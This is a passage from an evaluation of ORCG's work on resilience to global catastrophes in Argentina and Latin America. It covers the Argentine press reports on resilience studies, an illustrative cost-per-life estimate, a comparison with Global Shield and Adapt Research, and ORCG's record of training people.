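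Argentine news outlets covered the country's resilience in the second half of 2026. Perfil published *Argentina sería uno de los países más seguros ante una catástrofe global* (2026) on 27 August and followed it eight days later with *RDC* (2026), which named territory, climate and food production as the factors that matter. Between the two, La Nación carried a story from Colombia's *El Tiempo*, *Un estudio determinó cuáles son los países mejor preparados* (2026). In October the local outlet La Brújula 24 covered a nuclear winter simulation in *Una simulación de invierno nuclear ubica a la Argentina como posible refugio* (2026), which included a specialist's warning that the simulation was experimental and depended on its assumptions. None of the four headlines or summaries credits ORCG.

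Most of this coverage seems to go back to one study. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on what makes societies more or less resilient to global catastrophes, citing over 200 works. If ORCG's Argentine research is among them, that shows only that careful reviewers found it. ORCG credits the idea that Argentina could feed itself to a study that Xia and colleagues published in 2022, before ORCG's first team existed.

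The headlines are also more optimistic than the research. *No place to hide?*, the preprint of the same study, found no place on Earth that could withstand every kind of catastrophe. It singled out Australia and New Zealand as broadly resilient but argued that even they would need trade and international cooperation. Live Science's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?* put Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand just behind Australia. But Jehn told Live Science that making the right decisions "depends on whether your country has functional governance", and ORCG's own country matrix gave Argentina a negative score for government effectiveness.

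The newspaper coverage gives officials who want to raise the subject an article to cite, but a minister who reads that Argentina is among the safest countries in the world may see less reason to prepare. Either way, the coverage is poor evidence of ORCG's influence.

### What a life saved might cost

Donors who compare causes usually want a cost per life saved. The following example is illustrative and does not estimate the value of any ORCG project. Suppose there is a 1% chance in the next ten years of a disaster in which good preparation could save 10 million lives, and a 0.1% chance that a $100,000 project leads to that preparation. The expected number of lives saved is then

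0.01 × 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 100,

or $1,000 a life. That would be an excellent use of money, since even the best charities in global health need several thousand dollars to save a life.

If the project's chance of success were a hundred times lower, at 0.001%, the expected number of lives saved would fall to one, at a cost of $100,000. A donor would see the same staff, report and meetings in both cases. To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, the project would need a 0.02% chance of success, or 1 in 5,000. Nobody can tell from a proposal whether its chance is 1 in 1,000, which would make it a bargain, or 1 in 100,000, which would make it a waste of money.

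Experience wouldn't settle the question. At 1% a decade, the disaster happens about once in a thousand years, so an effective project and a useless one will almost certainly have the same record of no disasters. If the disaster did strike, researchers could count the deaths in a country that had prepared, but not the deaths it would have suffered without the project. They would also need thousands of similar projects to tell such small chances apart, and only a handful exist.

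People who need such numbers therefore have to guess them. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), which considers a disaster even worse than nuclear winter, does so openly. It gives Argentina a 10% chance of survival, and Australia and New Zealand 20% each, although Argentina's food stores would last nearly 44 months, compared with 19 in Australia and 16 in New Zealand. The estimates start from the author's personal odds that each country could produce enough of some unusual food, such as fat synthesized from fossil fuels, before its stores ran out. Each country's odds are then cut by a quarter in case its institutions fail. Planning like ORCG's might reduce that cut, but lowering it from 25% to 24% would raise Argentina's odds only from 10% to about 10.1%, a change that nobody could measure.

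Breaking the chance of success into parts helps because some of them can be observed. In the example, the 0.1% could be a 1% chance that the government adopts a plan, multiplied by a 10% chance that the plan works when disaster strikes. Adoption is a matter of public record. Splitting the estimate also makes it possible to count government spending, which the simple version leaves out. If adopting the plan would commit the government to spending $50 million, the expected public cost is $500,000, and the total rises from $1,000 to $6,000 a life.

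A donor who made this kind of estimate for Argentina in 2023 should have revised it sharply in April 2026, when the government adopted a plan without the chapter. The chapter's chance of adoption under that plan is now close to zero, unless officials add the subject in a later revision. One failure is weak evidence, though more than donors in this field usually get, so the donor should also become somewhat more doubtful about similar proposals, such as the one ORCG hoped to make in Brazil.

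### Comparison with Global Shield and Adapt Research

Global Shield lobbies governments to prepare for all global catastrophic risks together, which makes it the closest large counterpart to ORCG's policy work. ORCG named it a partner in 2024. Longterm Wiki's grant database entry *General support of Global Shield* records $424,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and another $2.3 million in February 2025 for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* also lists $3 million that outside donors gave on its advice in October 2023 to launch an organization, probably Global Shield.

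Adapt Research, the company of New Zealand researcher Matt Boyd, is much smaller. Boyd also runs a charity called Islands for the Future of Humanity and often works with Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago. In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson discuss a draft briefing on New Zealand's long-term resilience to hazards, which the prime minister's department and the environment ministry presented in August 2025.

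| | ORCG | Global Shield | Adapt Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known money | $355,010 in three grants, plus up to $95,000 in donations | $2.7 million in two grants, and probably $3 million before that | Unclear; it is a private company |
| People | Six or seven | A professional staff of unclear size | Boyd, often with Wilson |
| Access to government | An invitation from an Argentine official; contact with EU lawmakers and OECD delegations | Lobbying national governments is its main work | Can comment on draft government briefings |
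| Documented result | A chapter in a working manual, by its own account | None in the grant records | A published article; its effect on the briefing is unclear |

ORCG blamed its funding crisis on the boom in AI funding, but Global Shield won its $2.3 million for work across all the risks only two months before ORCG's emergency appeal for $55,000. At least one funder was evidently willing to pay for such work. ORCG's trouble may have had as much to do with its region, its limited record or its reliance on small funding requests as with its choice of subjects.

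Global Shield is not necessarily the better use of money. The February 2025 grant alone would have funded ORCG for about 12 years at its late 2023 rate of spending, so Global Shield has to achieve much more to justify the cost. It might do so, because a small change in American policy can matter more than a large one in a poorer country, and experienced lobbyists with secure salaries can wait out a change of government. But the same five questions apply to Global Shield. For example, it can't take credit for the United States' law on managing global catastrophic risks, which Congress passed ten months before the 2023 seed grant.

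An evaluator's job is easiest in New Zealand, where government departments have to publish long-term briefings at least every three years and consult the public on drafts. Anyone can compare the draft, Boyd and Wilson's comments and the final version. An evaluator would still have to consider other causes of any changes, such as Covid-19 and the severe cyclone in 2023. ORCG was spread over several countries and three kinds of risk, and never followed one government document from draft to adoption. A specialist watching one country can do that without a large budget.

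Founders Pledge's more recent grants are closer in size to ORCG's projects. In October 2026 it gave $100,000 for continuing dialogues on AI and nuclear risk, $80,000 for discussions of how a conflict in space could turn nuclear, and $70,000 for a study of whether an independent centre could monitor events in orbit. The benefits of these projects are no easier to observe than those of a food plan for Brazil. The fund lists counterfactual impact first among its considerations and accepts what it calls "hits-based bets", in which a few large successes make up for many failures.

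On that approach, the failed chapter does not show that ORCG was a bad bet. But a funder can excuse almost any failure this way, so it should agree with the applicant beforehand on what would count as failure. In Argentina, the two could have specified the document, the subject it had to cover and a deadline.

### Training people and building a field

ORCG's second goal, which had interested both Manifund regrantors, is to draw people in the region into careers working on these risks. Progress on this is easier to check than influence on policy, because an evaluator can follow individual people's careers.

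Guillem Bas, who rose from intern to AI policy lead, is the clearest success. In December 2023 JorgeTorresC and colleagues reported that the bank Santander and CIDOB, an international affairs think tank in Barcelona, had included him in a list of 35 people under 35. Mónica Ulloa spoke at academic events in Ecuador, Oxford and Colombia that year. But neither was a beginner, and Bas might have gone into AI policy without ORCG.

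Even so, the training was inexpensive. ORCG's spending in 2023 was less than $19,000 for each of the seven people on its first team, and many one-year master's degrees cost more. The money also paid for four reports, and the team gained experience negotiating with a ministry, which those degrees don't provide.

It is harder to say whether ORCG helped to build a wider field. A Spanish-speaking effective altruism community already existed and held a large conference in Latin America in January 2023, before ORCG's first team started. The EA Forum's index of posts shows that others were building the field at the same time. One 2024 post looked back on the first conference on global catastrophic risks for Spanish speakers, and another reported results from Carreras con Impacto, an outreach programme for Latin American students. By 2026 there were plans for a Spanish-language newsletter on AI safety,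 a Spanish-speaking AI safety community that met in Madrid, and a map of AI safety in Latin America.

The growth is mostly in AI. Of the 21 posts in the index from 2025 and 2026, seven are about AI, two are about animals, and most of the others announce or review conferences and retreats. None of the titles is about food security, biosecurity or disaster planning. The index is incomplete, omitting even ORCG's emergency appeal of April 2025, but it contains no sign that a Spanish-speaking field has formed around the subjects ORCG was struggling to fund.

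There is a good case for making the development of people's skills the first priority. ORCG lost most of what it had built in Argentina because of one election, but people keep their skills when a government loses power. An agronomist who had learned to model how a nuclear war would affect harvests could still be advising Argentine officials in ten years. But ORCG had no Argentine on its first team, so it had no former colleague in Buenos Aires to continue its work.

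Fields such as biosecurity also lose trained people when only AI has money for jobs. A donor could pay to train a biosecurity specialist who then becomes an AI policy analyst. That may still be a good result, but it does not prepare hospitals for a pandemic.

Policy work and training partly overlap, because people learn policy work by doing it. ORCG might have got more from the same money by hiring its trainees in the country whose plan it wanted to change. Paying a junior researcher at an Argentine university to follow the disaster plan for three years would have cost about $72,000 at ORCG's advertised salary. Even if the plan had still omitted the chapter, Argentina would have had someone who knew the subject and the officials.

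The current evidence that ORCG trained capable people is better than the evidence that it changed any policy. Someone could test the claim about training further by listing ORCG's former staff, its essay contest finalists and the people who attended its events, finding out where they work now, and asking what led them there. The answers would be partly guesswork, since people are not good at judging what careers they would have had without ORCG. But the exercise would take a few weeks and cost far less than another regional report.
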